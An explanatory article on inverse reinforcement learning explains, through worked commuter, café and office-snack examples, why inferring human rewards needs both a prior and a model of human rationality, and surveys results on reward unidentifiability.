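# Why inverse reinforcement learning needs a prior over preferences and a model of human rationality, and why simple models lead to exact imitation

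## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what must be assumed before it can start?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. The agent is usually a person, and what they want is represented by a reward function, which assigns each situation a number for how much the person values it. IRL developed within machine learning, though economists had long tried to infer preferences from people's choices. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) describes uses such as teaching a model helicopter difficult manoeuvres from an expert pilot's flights and predicting the routes that taxi drivers take. AI safety researchers have the more ambitious hope that a machine could learn human values this way, without anyone having to write them down.

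### From rewards to behaviour, and back

Inverse reinforcement learning takes its vocabulary from ordinary reinforcement learning, which works in the opposite direction, from rewards to behaviour. For example, a woman travels to work every morning by bicycle or by bus. The situations she can be in are called *states*: at home, at work on time, and at work late. The things she can do in a state are called *actions*, and at home she has two, cycling and taking the bus. Cycling always gets her to work on time, while the bus does so on two days out of three.

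Her *reward function*, R, gives a number to each state, or to each state and action. Suppose she gets 10 for arriving on time, 0 for arriving late, −2 for the effort of cycling, and 0 for sitting on the bus. A *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future; here γ is 0.9. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "at home, always cycle".

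The quantity that matters most in what follows is the action value, Q(s, a). It is the total discounted reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and follows some policy from then on. When that later policy is the best one available, the usual symbol is Q*. In the example:

Q*(home, cycle) = −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7

Q*(home, bus) = 0 + 0.9 × (2/3 × 10) = 6

A reinforcement learning system looks for the policy with the highest value, and here that policy is to cycle.

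A neighbour at the window sees her leave on the bicycle. He knows the roads and the bus line's record, and he would like to find the 10 and the 2, which he cannot observe. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998) posed this problem for machine learning: given measurements of an agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment, find the reward function the agent is optimising. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented the first algorithms. From here on, the woman is the *demonstrator*, and the system that watches her and then acts is the *learner*.

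The standard argument for IRL is that a reward function still identifies the best choice when circumstances change, while a copied policy may not. Suppose the city gives the bus its own lane and it is never late. The value of the bus rises to 9, against 7 for the bicycle. The reward function now favours the bus, but a learner that had copied the rule "always cycle" would still cycle. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) repeats in its introduction to the subject.

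### The two things that observation does not supply

Russell's formulation has an assumption tucked inside the word "optimising". The neighbour can infer something from the bicycle only if he already has a view on how a person with given wants would travel. He also needs some view on which wants are plausible to begin with. Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes both requirements explicit:

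P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

The learner is trying to find the left-hand side, the probability of each possible reward function given what the demonstrator did. (The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".) The last factor, P(R), is the *prior over preferences*, the probability of each reward function before the learner has seen any behaviour. The middle factor is the *behaviour model*, a model of human rationality that gives the probability that a person with reward function R would behave as the demonstrator did.

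Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put IRL in this form. They assumed that the demonstrator is trying to maximise total reward and is not, say, trying out actions at random to explore. They also assumed that her policy stays the same over time. The second assumption lets the learner treat each observed choice as a separate piece of evidence and multiply the probabilities together. For a single choice they used an exponential formula, the *Boltzmann model*:

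P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s. Better actions are likelier, but no action is impossible. The parameter β sets how strongly value governs choice. For the commuter the values differ by 1, so with β = 1 the probability that she cycles is e⁷ / (e⁷ + e⁶) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, which leaves 27% for the bus. Only the difference between the values matters here, and 107 against 106 would give the same split. With β = 0 she might as well toss a coin. With β = 5 she cycles on more than 99% of mornings.

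*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the formula to Luce's 1959 work on choice, which predates IRL. The paper warns that the formula describes an inability to pick the best action reliably, not how someone learns or explores. The formula is still the usual choice. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, adopts it as "the standard Boltzmann rationality model", together with a prior over rewards.

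To see how much the two assumptions matter, suppose the neighbour considers just two hypotheses. The drawbacks of cycling reduce the bicycle's value to the woman by either 2, as above, or 4. If they reduce it by 4, the bicycle is worth 5 to her and the bus 6, and she cycles only 27% of the time. He watches for three mornings, and she cycles on all three.

| Prior probability that cycling costs her only 2 | Assumed β | Probability after three mornings of cycling |
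|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 95% |
| 10% | 1 | 69% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 57% |

The evidence is the same in every row. Each morning on the bicycle multiplies the odds in favour of the lower cost by e^β, which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 1.1 when β is 0.1. A neighbour who assumes a β near 0 thinks people choose almost at random, and so learns almost nothing from watching them.

In this toy case, observing more mornings would reduce the effect of a mistaken prior, because the two hypotheses predict different behaviour. When two reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour, no number of mornings can change the odds between them, so those odds depend only on the prior. More mornings don't correct a mistaken behaviour model either, because the learner uses that model to interpret each morning.

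The usual IRL set-up also assumes a known model of how the world responds to actions and a clean record of states paired with actions, as Steinhardt and Evans point out in a post for the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning. These assumptions are reasonable for a driver parking a car, but not for a collection of online videos. A learner could in principle check both against the world, but it cannot check the link from wants to behaviour in the same way, because the wants never appear in the data.

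### Choosing a prior

Ramachandran and Amir suggest different priors over rewards for different situations. If the learner knows nothing about the rewards, it can treat all values within some range as equally likely. For the many real tasks with rewards in only a few states, they suggest a Gaussian or Laplacian prior, which concentrates probability near zero. For planning problems, where most states are worth little and a few goals are worth a lot, they suggest a prior with one peak at each end of the range.

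They also built a prior for adventure games in which a player explores a dungeon for treasure. They made the rewards of neighbouring states correlated, reasoning that whether a door is locked no longer matters once the player has the treasure. Each of these choices is an assumption about what demonstrators tend to want, and the learner needs it before observing any behaviour.

### Methods that look free of assumptions

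Much of the IRL literature never mentions a prior. Ng and Russell's original method, for example, uses no explicit probability distribution over human preferences. It keeps only the reward functions under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. From these, it picks one that maximizes the gap in value between her action and the next best action, minus a penalty for large rewards.

This procedure still contains a prior. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and the learner knows it completely, the procedure returns the most probable reward function under their Bayesian model with a Laplacian prior. This is because the logarithm of a Laplacian density falls in proportion to the absolute size of the reward, so maximising the probability is equivalent to subtracting a penalty on size.

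Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to most of the methods then in use. For each method, they found a prior and a behaviour model under which its output is the most probable reward function.

The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes *maximum margin* methods as looking for a single reward function under which the demonstration beats every alternative by a fixed margin. Choi and Kim reconstruct one such method as a Gaussian prior combined with a demanding model of human behaviour, in which a demonstration becomes less likely the further its value falls short of the best attainable.

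*Maximum entropy* methods choose the most spread-out probability distribution over behaviour that matches the demonstrator's average record on chosen features, such as time spent on main roads. In a world without chance events, the probability of a whole course of action then rises exponentially with its total reward. Choi and Kim find a uniform prior in these methods. This prior is still an assumption, because it is uniform only over the weights of the features the designer chose, and other features would give a different prior.

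So a designer who doesn't state the two assumptions still makes them. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) treats the behaviour model as part of the problem, which is incomplete without one. It uses three such models: perfect optimality, the Boltzmann model, and the maximum causal entropy model, a relative of the Boltzmann model in which the value of an action includes the effect of randomness in the agent's own future choices.

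### Two purposes that are easy to confuse

People want reward functions for different reasons, and how much a wrong assumption costs depends on the reason.

One purpose of inverse reinforcement learning is to perform a task as well as an expert does. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that guarantees the learner's performance comes close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though the learner may never recover that function. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the procedure as a contest between two components. One looks for a "reward" that distinguishes the expert from every policy tried so far, and the other looks for a new policy that this reward cannot distinguish from the expert. The reward function is only a means of finding a policy. Skalse (2025), in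 *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accepts that for imitation it isn't fundamentally important whether the inferred preferences are the real ones, as long as they help.

The other purpose is to find out what a person wants, so as to serve her better than she serves herself. Skalse argues that it is then crucial for the inferred preferences to capture the demonstrator's true intentions as faithfully as possible. If the commuter takes the bus on 27% of mornings through inattention, a learner that reproduces her habits gets her an average reward of 6.73 a morning. A learner that has correctly inferred her reward function cycles every day, which gets her 7, and switches to the bus when the bus lane opens. But a learner can leave out those inattentive bus rides only if its behaviour model treats them as mistakes and not as part of what she wants.

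Choi and Kim's experiments suggest that a method can find a good policy without recovering the true reward closely. They ran several methods on simulated grids with known reward weights. On a 24 by 24 grid with 36 features, the maximum entropy method's weights were about 6 units from the true ones, yet its policy lost only 0.33 in value. The maximum margin method's weights were within 0.85 of the true ones, but its policy lost 10.74. This comparison is rough. Choi and Kim attribute the margin method's poor performance to the small amount of training data. Skalse also objects to raw distance as a measure, because two reward functions can be close by that measure and differ greatly in substance, or the reverse. Still, good performance does not prove that a learner has found the right reward.

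Researchers also disagree about which reward function the learner should act on once it has assigned probabilities to the candidates. Ramachandran and Amir showed that a learner that wants to minimise its expected loss should act on the average of all the candidates, weighted by probability. Choi and Kim objected with an example, a chain of five states, in which a learner acting on that average departs from the demonstrator in one state. They count this as an error, which it is in their example because they made the demonstrator optimal. With a real person, it is less clear whether the learner has misread her preferences or noticed a mistake she made.

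### Why alignment researchers took it up

Interest in IRL as a safety technique is due mostly to Stuart Russell. As Steinhardt and Evans describe the proposal, artificial agents would learn human values and act on them, and these agents would eventually be far more powerful than any human and act on a far broader scale. IRL is appealing partly because it can potentially learn from any record of human behaviour, whereas other kinds of training need people to label examples one by one.

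*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the idea to define the alignment problem as a game between a human and a robot. The human's reward function determines the payoff of both, but the robot does not know that function at the start.

Such proposals depend on the second purpose. People can't demonstrate abilities they don't have, so a learner with those abilities would have to act on what people want in situations where it has nobody to copy. The two assumptions are also hardest to test in those situations. A designer can check whether a helicopter flies well by watching it, but has no direct record of people's values to compare with the ones a machine has inferred.

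## Why can behaviour alone not reveal a reward, so that a prior is needed?

Suppose the learner's behaviour model is exactly right, including how often the demonstrator makes mistakes, and the learner can watch for as long as it likes. (Whether anyone could have such a model is a separate problem.) The learner still cannot work out the reward function, and three hypotheses are enough to show why.

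### Five afternoons at a café

A man takes a break every afternoon and can walk across the park to a café, go down to the canteen, or stay at his desk. He walks to the café five days in a row. A colleague considers three explanations: the man wants coffee, he likes the walk, or he is indifferent among the three options. Under either of the first two explanations, he chooses the café with probability 0.9 each day. Under the third, he chooses it with probability 1/3.

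| Explanation | Prior | Probability of five café days | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants coffee | 0.6 | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Likes the walk | 0.3 | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Indifferent | 0.1 | (1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.004 | 0.001 |

Five afternoons almost rule out indifference, but "wants coffee" is still exactly twice as likely as "likes the walk", because each day's behaviour was equally probable under both explanations. After five hundred such afternoons the ratio would still be 2 to 1. A second colleague who started with those two priors swapped would end with 0.33 for "wants coffee" and 0.67 for "likes the walk", and more afternoons of the same kind would never make the two colleagues agree.

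Once the café closes, observing him for a single afternoon gives more evidence about what he wants than any number of afternoons when it was open. A man who likes the walk will probably still go, say with probability 0.9 as before, while a man who wants coffee has little reason to, say 0.05. If he goes, the odds in favour of the walk rise by a factor of 18, and the probability that he wants coffee falls from 67% to about 10%. If he doesn't go, that probability rises to about 95%.

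### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

The colleague had three candidates, but a learner that considers every possible reward function has infinitely many, and whole families of them fit the same behaviour.

The simplest misfit is a reward of zero everywhere. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In the notation of Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, policy π is optimal for reward R exactly when, for every action a,

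(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here R is a list with one reward for each state, I is the identity matrix, and P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of each state to someone who follows the policy. The condition therefore means that she could not do better in any state by taking action a once and then returning to her policy. A reward of zero turns the condition into 0 ≥ 0, which holds for every policy in every environment. Amin and Singh add that an algorithm guaranteed to recognise a zero reward would have to get some other reward wrong, since a person who cares about nothing may happen to act like a person who cares about something.

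The colleague avoided this problem only because his behaviour model assumes that an indifferent man picks at random. If the model instead assumed that people choose any optimal action, an indifferent man could go to the café every day.

The units of reward are also ambiguous. If the demonstrator is optimal, multiplying all her rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, changes nothing she does in any environment. Amin and Singh treat the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) as two representations of the same incentives, and see no point in trying to tell them apart. That seems right for a single person, though the units would matter to a learner that had to weigh one person's wants against another's. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator does reveal the scale if the learner knows β. Doubling all the rewards of the commuter in the earlier example would double the gap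 between her two options, so she would cycle on 88% of mornings instead of 73%. But halving β would cancel this effect exactly, so a learner that doesn't know β can't infer the scale from her behaviour.

A less obvious ambiguity came out of attempts to speed up ordinary reinforcement learning. Designers often add small rewards as hints, for example for each step towards a goal, and a badly chosen hint can change what the system ends up doing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Take any function Φ that gives a number, called a potential, to each state. Then add to the reward for each move from state s to state s′ the amount

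γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential shaping*. Over a whole course of action the additions cancel in pairs, because whatever the agent gains on entering a state it loses, after discounting, on leaving it. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state, which the agent cannot change. The best policy therefore stays the best in every environment. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from rescaling, any other change to the rewards may alter the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment. Potential shaping is useful to a designer adding hints, but for a learner trying to recover a reward function, every choice of Φ yields another candidate.

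Finally, behaviour reveals little about the rewards in states where nobody has seen the demonstrator. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much these rewards can vary. An optimal demonstrator visits only the states on her best route, so the rewards elsewhere can take almost any value, as long as they don't make it worthwhile for her to leave that route. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes every action sooner or later, so with unlimited data only the rewards in states she cannot reach remain unconstrained. With finite data, the learner also knows very little about the rewards in states she can reach but rarely visits.

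### The full set of rewards for a noisy demonstrator

For the maximum causal entropy model it is possible to write down every reward function that fits a given policy. With V(s) for the value of a state, the model consists of two equations:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

π(a|s) = exp(β (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. Taking the logarithm of the second equation, substituting the first and rearranging gives

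R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

The learner can estimate π by watching and is assumed to know β, γ and how the environment works, but it never observes V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the policy does not constrain V at all. For any function V, the formula gives the only reward function for which the observed policy is optimal in this model and V is the true value function. The main step of the proof shows that the true values under this reward equal the chosen V. The largest difference between them can be at most γ times itself, and since γ is less than 1, it must be zero.

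Counting the unknowns makes the result less surprising. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n free parameters, one for each state, which are the values of V.

The commuter example shows how different the candidate rewards can be. The roads, γ = 0.9 and β = 1 stay as before, and we assume that the day's rewards end when she arrives and that arriving late is worth 0. Each row of the table below has a different value for being at work on time and the same value for her being at home, with the other rewards calculated from the formula.

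| Reward for arriving on time | Reward for cycling | Reward for taking the bus | Cycles now | Cycles once the bus is never late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2 | 0 | 73% | 12% |
| 0 | 7 | 6 | 73% | 73% |
| 20 | −11 | −6 | 73% | under 1% |

The first row describes the original woman. The second woman doesn't mind when she arrives and enjoys cycling a little more than taking the bus. The third is desperate to be on time and dislikes both cycling and the bus. On the present roads, nobody could tell the three apart even from an infinite record of their morning trips, but they behave quite differently when the city opens the bus lane.

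The second row came from a formula related to potential shaping, which preserves the best policy in every environment when the reward for a bus ride can depend on how the ride turns out. But the 6 for taking the bus in the table is an average over punctual and late rides at the old bus's rate of delay, so it is out of date once the delays stop. Cao and colleagues note that shaping potentials describe what stays the same across all environments, while their formula describes every reward that fits the behaviour in one environment.

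Letting rewards depend on outcomes doesn't solve the learner's problem. Suppose the woman gets 3 from a bus ride that arrives on time and −6 from one that arrives late. If two rides in three are on time, her average is 0, and she behaves exactly like a woman who gets 0 from every ride. Once the bus lane makes every ride punctual, the first woman gets 3 every morning, while the second still gets 0. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If rewards can depend on the next state, a reward function that perfectly fits behaviour in the old environment can imply any average reward for each action wherever the new environment works differently.

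A demonstrator who makes mistakes of a known kind reveals more about her reward function than a perfect one does. If a perfect commuter cycles, the learner can infer only that cycling is at least as good as the bus, whereas if she makes mistakes of a known kind and takes the bus on 27% of mornings, it can infer that cycling is better by 1. Skalse and colleagues find that the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models leave the same ambiguity about the reward, and that optimal behaviour leaves more. The extra information is reliable only if the assumption about her mistakes is right, because the learner infers it from their exact frequencies.

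### Watching in more than one environment

One remedy, suggested by the café's closure and the bus lane, is to watch the same person in different circumstances. For the commuter, two sets are enough. If x is her reward for arriving on time and c is her reward for cycling minus her reward for taking the bus, then the gap in value between cycling and taking the bus is c + 0.3x on the old roads, since cycling raises her chance of being on time by a third and 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. With the bus lane, the gap is just c. With β = 1, the gap equals the logarithm of the odds that she cycles, which the neighbour can work out from her behaviour. It is 1 before the bus lane and −2 after it, so c = −2 and x = 10, which rules out the other two rows of the table.

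Cao and colleagues generalised this. If two agents have the same reward function but different discount factors, or live in environments that respond differently to their actions, their two policies together usually determine the reward function up to an added constant, provided the discount factors or environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of reward shaping: identification fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can give the same function.

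They also ran a numerical test with 10 states and 5 actions, giving 50 unknown rewards. They gave the learner the complete policy of an agent with a discount factor of 0.95. From six random starting points, it found reward functions that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true one. When they added the policy of an agent with the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.25, the learner recovered the true rewards up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

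Two environments that barely differ help little in practice. If the bus had improved only from 67% to 70% punctual, the gap would have changed from c + 0.3x to c + 0.27x. An error of 0.1 in either measured log-odds would shift the estimate of x by more than 3, compared with about 0.3 for the bus lane. Cao and colleagues warn about this sensitivity because any real learner has to estimate policies from samples.

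Amin and Singh asked what a learner could infer about an optimal demonstrator's rewards if it could choose the environments she acts in and her rewards depended only on the state. Their method first has her choose between pairs of states, which reveals the best and the worst. For each remaining state, it then has her choose between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until it finds the point at which she switches. Each environment tests many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error. Unless she is indifferent between all states, the learner can find her rewards as precisely as it likes, up to a shift and rescaling.

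They concede that no experimenter has that kind of power over a person's life. In their more realistic test, an agent moved through a 10 by 10 maze, and the experimenter could move only the walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. They first tried to infer these values from a single maze. Across 100 mazes and a range of settings, even their best result misjudged at least one square by more than 5 on average. They report that it worked well to choose a series of mazes that ruled out as many reward functions as possible.

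How much this helps with human values depends on how closely human lives resemble a series of mazes. People move house, change jobs and lose their favourite cafés, so a long record of behaviour contains many natural experiments. But the theorems require the reward function to stay the same across environments, and a person who moves to another city may come to want different things. The learner must also know each agent's discount factor, which, like the reward, cannot be observed. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the ambiguity remains even in the cooperative version of the problem, where the human can act to inform the robot, if the two share only one environment.

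### Where priors come from

When several reward functions fit the data, we need another way to choose among them or spread probability over them. Designers have mostly done this by hand, through their choice of features. For example, Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. This gives every other reward function a prior probability of zero, which no data can raise under Bayes' rule. If the colleague's list of features had included coffee but not walking, he would have become certain about the coffee.

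A related choice is to assume that rewards depend only on states, not on actions. Cao and colleagues show that under some conditions this makes the reward unique, up to a constant, even in a single environment. But the unique reward can still be wrong. For the commuter, the assumption sets c = 0, so 0.3x = 1 and x is about 3.3 instead of 10. The learner would then predict that she cycles on half of mornings once the bus lane opens, when in fact she cycles on 12%. Her behaviour on the old roads would not have shown that the assumption was false.

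A softer preference is for sparse reward functions, which are zero in most states. The size penalty in Ng and Russell's original method has this effect. It would favour one reward at the café over many small ones along the path, which seems sensible if the person is running an errand but not if they are out for a stroll. The true reward in the maze experiment was sparse, with only six squares out of a hundred worth anything, but using a sparsity penalty with a single maze still did badly. A prior can correctly favour sparse rewards and still fail to pick out the true one from many equally sparse alternatives.

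A prior can also favour simple reward functions, for instance by halving a function's probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. This makes contrived candidates, such as the third row of the commuter's table, less probable. It does little to separate the first two rows, or a reward for coffee from a reward for walking, because each of these takes only a few words to describe. Which one is shorter depends on the description language, which the designer also chooses.

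A learner might instead get its prior from experience. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the thought that people can guess a stranger's goal from one or two actions because they have seen so many other people pursue goals. A household robot's tasks differ, but in nearly all of them it should avoid obstacles and keep a reasonable distance from people. Their method uses a neural network that computes rewards from images, and it trains the network's starting parameters, θ, on a collection of tasks with demonstrations. For each task it

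1. takes a few demonstrations and adjusts θ by gradient descent to fit them, which gives parameters φ for that task;
2. measures how probable other demonstrations of the same task are under the reward function with parameters φ;
3. changes θ so that next time the adjusted parameters do better on those other demonstrations.

After training, the learner adapts to a new task by making the same small adjustment from θ. This makes reward functions within a few steps of θ easier to reach than distant ones, so θ works like a prior. Xu and colleagues report that in two domains with image inputs, their method needed substantially fewer demonstrations than existing methods. They also describe earlier work that extended Bayesian IRL to several tasks with a shared prior. That work aimed to explain the tasks already seen, whereas Xu and colleagues aim to learn new ones quickly.

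Learned priors are probably the most promising of these options, since they replace some of the designer's guesses with evidence. But the method assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. The score in the second step also depends only on how well a reward function predicts demonstrations, so training cannot favour the true reward over another that predicts them equally well. For example, if the café was open in every training task, θ will contain no information about whether people go there for the coffee, though it may contain a good deal if the café was sometimes closed.

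A designer can also choose by convention among the reward functions that fit the behaviour. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to pick one and proves how accurately a finite sample recovers it. These guarantees apply to the reward function the rule selects, which may not be the demonstrator's own.

### Does enough data make the prior irrelevant?

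As the café example shows, data can outweigh a prior only between reward functions that predict different behaviour in the situations observed. Statisticians often reassure people that the data will do this, but even between such reward functions it can be slow. Suppose one explanation gives the café a probability of 0.90 each day and another gives it 0.89. If the first is true, shifting the odds by a factor of 20 takes about 5,700 afternoons on average, which is more than fifteen years of daily walks.

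The better reply is that this ambiguity doesn't matter, because reward functions that predict the same behaviour are equivalent for practical purposes. According to Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. Most kinds of data meet this condition when the purpose is to find an optimal policy for the environment in which the demonstrator acted.

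The reply fails when the circumstances change, as with the bus lane. It can also fail when they stay the same, because a learner may have options that the demonstrator never had. Suppose a robot in the man's office can fetch coffee from the café and bring it to his desk at three. This helps him if he wants coffee, but spoils something he enjoys if he likes the walk. His five walks fit both explanations equally well, so the robot's estimate that coffee is twice as likely to be his reason for going comes entirely from its prior.

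## Why is a model of human rationality needed, and can it be learned from the data?

An office puts out a bowl of sweets and a bowl of fruit every afternoon. One employee takes sweets on 70% of days and fruit on 30%, and a robot will soon start bringing her a snack. So far we have assumed that the learner has a correct model of behaviour. Without one, the robot can't even tell which snack she prefers. Each row of the table combines something she might want with a way she might choose, and each combination predicts that she takes sweets on exactly 70% of days.

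| What she wants | How she chooses | What the robot should bring |
|---|---|---|
| Sweets, which are worth 0.85 more to her than fruit | Noisily, by the Boltzmann model with β = 1 | Sweets every day |
| Fruit, by any margin | She gives in to the sight of the sweets on 70% of days, and otherwise takes what she prefers | Fruit every day, and it might hide the sweets |
| Fruit, which is worth 0.85 more to her than sweets | Perversely, by the Boltzmann model with β = −1, so that worse options are likelier | Fruit every day |
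| Neither | By habit, in a ratio of 70 to 30, whatever the snacks are worth to her | Either |

(The 0.85 is the logarithm of 70/30.) A robot that brings sweets every day corrects her slips on the other 30% of days if she is noisy, but deprives her of the little fruit she was managing to eat if she is tempted. As with the man who walked to the café, observing more afternoons of the same kind can't show which explanation is right.

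Most people would immediately dismiss the perverse explanation and take the tempted one seriously. They would be right, but they would be relying on what they already know about people, because her record fits both explanations equally well.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* that the problem arises for every possible record of behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases, so it serves as the behaviour model. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with those wants and that way of choosing would do exactly what the demonstrator does.

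They make the learner's task easier by assuming it knows how the environment works and what the demonstrator would do in every state, so further observation would teach it nothing new. Policies are deterministic, but a state can include the demonstrator's whole history, so her behaviour can still look random, as in the split between sweets and fruit.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, take the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives, like the woman who chooses by habit. Her policy therefore doesn't rule out a single reward function. The conference version of the work, Mindermann and Armstrong's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, connects this to probability. A learner that doesn't know the planner has to average over all the possible ones:

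P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The left-hand side is the behaviour model that Bayes' rule requires. Computing it requires P(p), the probability of each planner, which the demonstrator's behaviour doesn't determine. Both versions compare this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

A helper's *regret* is the difference between the best achievable value under the true reward function and the value that the helper's policy achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the greatest regret any policy could incur. The snack example shows why the bound is half. Suppose sweets are worth either 0.85 more than fruit or 0.85 less. A robot that always brings the same snack might lose 0.85 a day. One that tosses a coin loses about 0.42 a day on average in either case, and no policy can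 guarantee a smaller average loss.

The general proof takes the reward function with the largest gap between its best and worst policies. Any policy falls in the bottom half of that range for either this reward function or its negative. Both are compatible with any behavior by the demonstrator, each under some planner. The theorem is about the worst case, so a learner with good information about planners could still do well on average, but that information must come from something other than the demonstrator's policy.

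The negative reward function −R can account for the same behavior as R without a strange new planner. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats R the way p would treat −R. If (p, R) is the true pair, then (−p, −R) produces the same policy, since the two minus signs cancel. The perverse woman in the table is the noisy woman with both planner and reward negated. A helper that confused the two would pursue the policy that is worst for her by her own standards.

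### Why watching her elsewhere doesn't settle it

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) relates reward ambiguity under a known behaviour model to potential shaping. Observing the same person in different environments usually reduces this ambiguity, but Mindermann and Armstrong point out that it need not reduce ambiguity about the planner.

Suppose the office moves the sweets into a cupboard, and the woman now takes them on only 20% of days. This doesn't establish that the sight of them was tempting her, although it looks like good evidence. A noisy woman who likes sweets more than fruit would do the same if the effort of opening the cupboard lowers her reward by 2.2. So would a perverse woman who prefers fruit, if she enjoys opening the cupboard and this adds 2.2 to her reward.

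Putting the fruit in the cupboard as well would help to separate temptation from effort. If effort was the reason, she should go back to taking sweets on 70% of days. If she stays at 20%, the learner can still hold that she prefers sweets by supposing that she likes them only when they have been on display. No experiment of this kind can rule out the perverse explanation, because the minus signs cancel in every environment.

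Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, discussed a similar case in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. Shah worried that a system might see a person eat cake and conclude that she doesn't care about her health. Filan replied that the system would also see her fasten her seatbelt, which is good evidence that she wants to live. But according to Shah, a system that assumed she acted optimally would conclude that she minds dying in an accident but not from an illness caused by cake. Such a system can always explain an inconsistency by adding another distinction to the reward function.

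More environments rule out some combinations of planner and reward. After the cupboard experiment, for instance, the learner knows that a woman who prefers sweets and chooses noisily must also dislike opening the cupboard. But every reward function is still possible with some planner.

Asking her directly is sensible, but her answer is one more piece of behaviour, and the learner still needs an assumption about how her answers depend on what she wants. People also give unstable answers. Mindermann and Armstrong cite survey research in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values.

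### Does simplicity pick out the true pair?

Scientific data always fit more than one hypothesis, and scientists usually prefer the simple ones. A planner that reliably does the opposite of what a person wants seems needlessly complicated, so one might expect this preference to rule it out.

Mindermann and Armstrong tested this idea with *Kolmogorov complexity*, which measures how complicated an object is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They consider three pairs that nobody would accept as a description of a human being:

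1. The *indifferent* planner returns the observed policy for every reward function. Its partner is a reward of zero everywhere.
2. The *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for everything else.
3. The *anti-greedy* planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and all the rewards of the greedy pair are negated.

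A robot that accepted the indifferent pair would have no reason to bring the woman one thing rather than another. A robot that accepted the greedy pair would bring sweets on exactly the days she would have taken them anyway. One that accepted the anti-greedy pair would bring fruit on those days and sweets on the others.

Yet the three pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so a few extra instructions turn any program for a compatible pair into a program for the policy. No program for a compatible pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of the three pairs consists of that shortest program plus a few lines, such as "return 1 if this is what she does, otherwise 0", so all three are within a small constant of the minimum. Negating a pair also takes only a few extra instructions,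 so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R). Engineers routinely negate both when they minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward.

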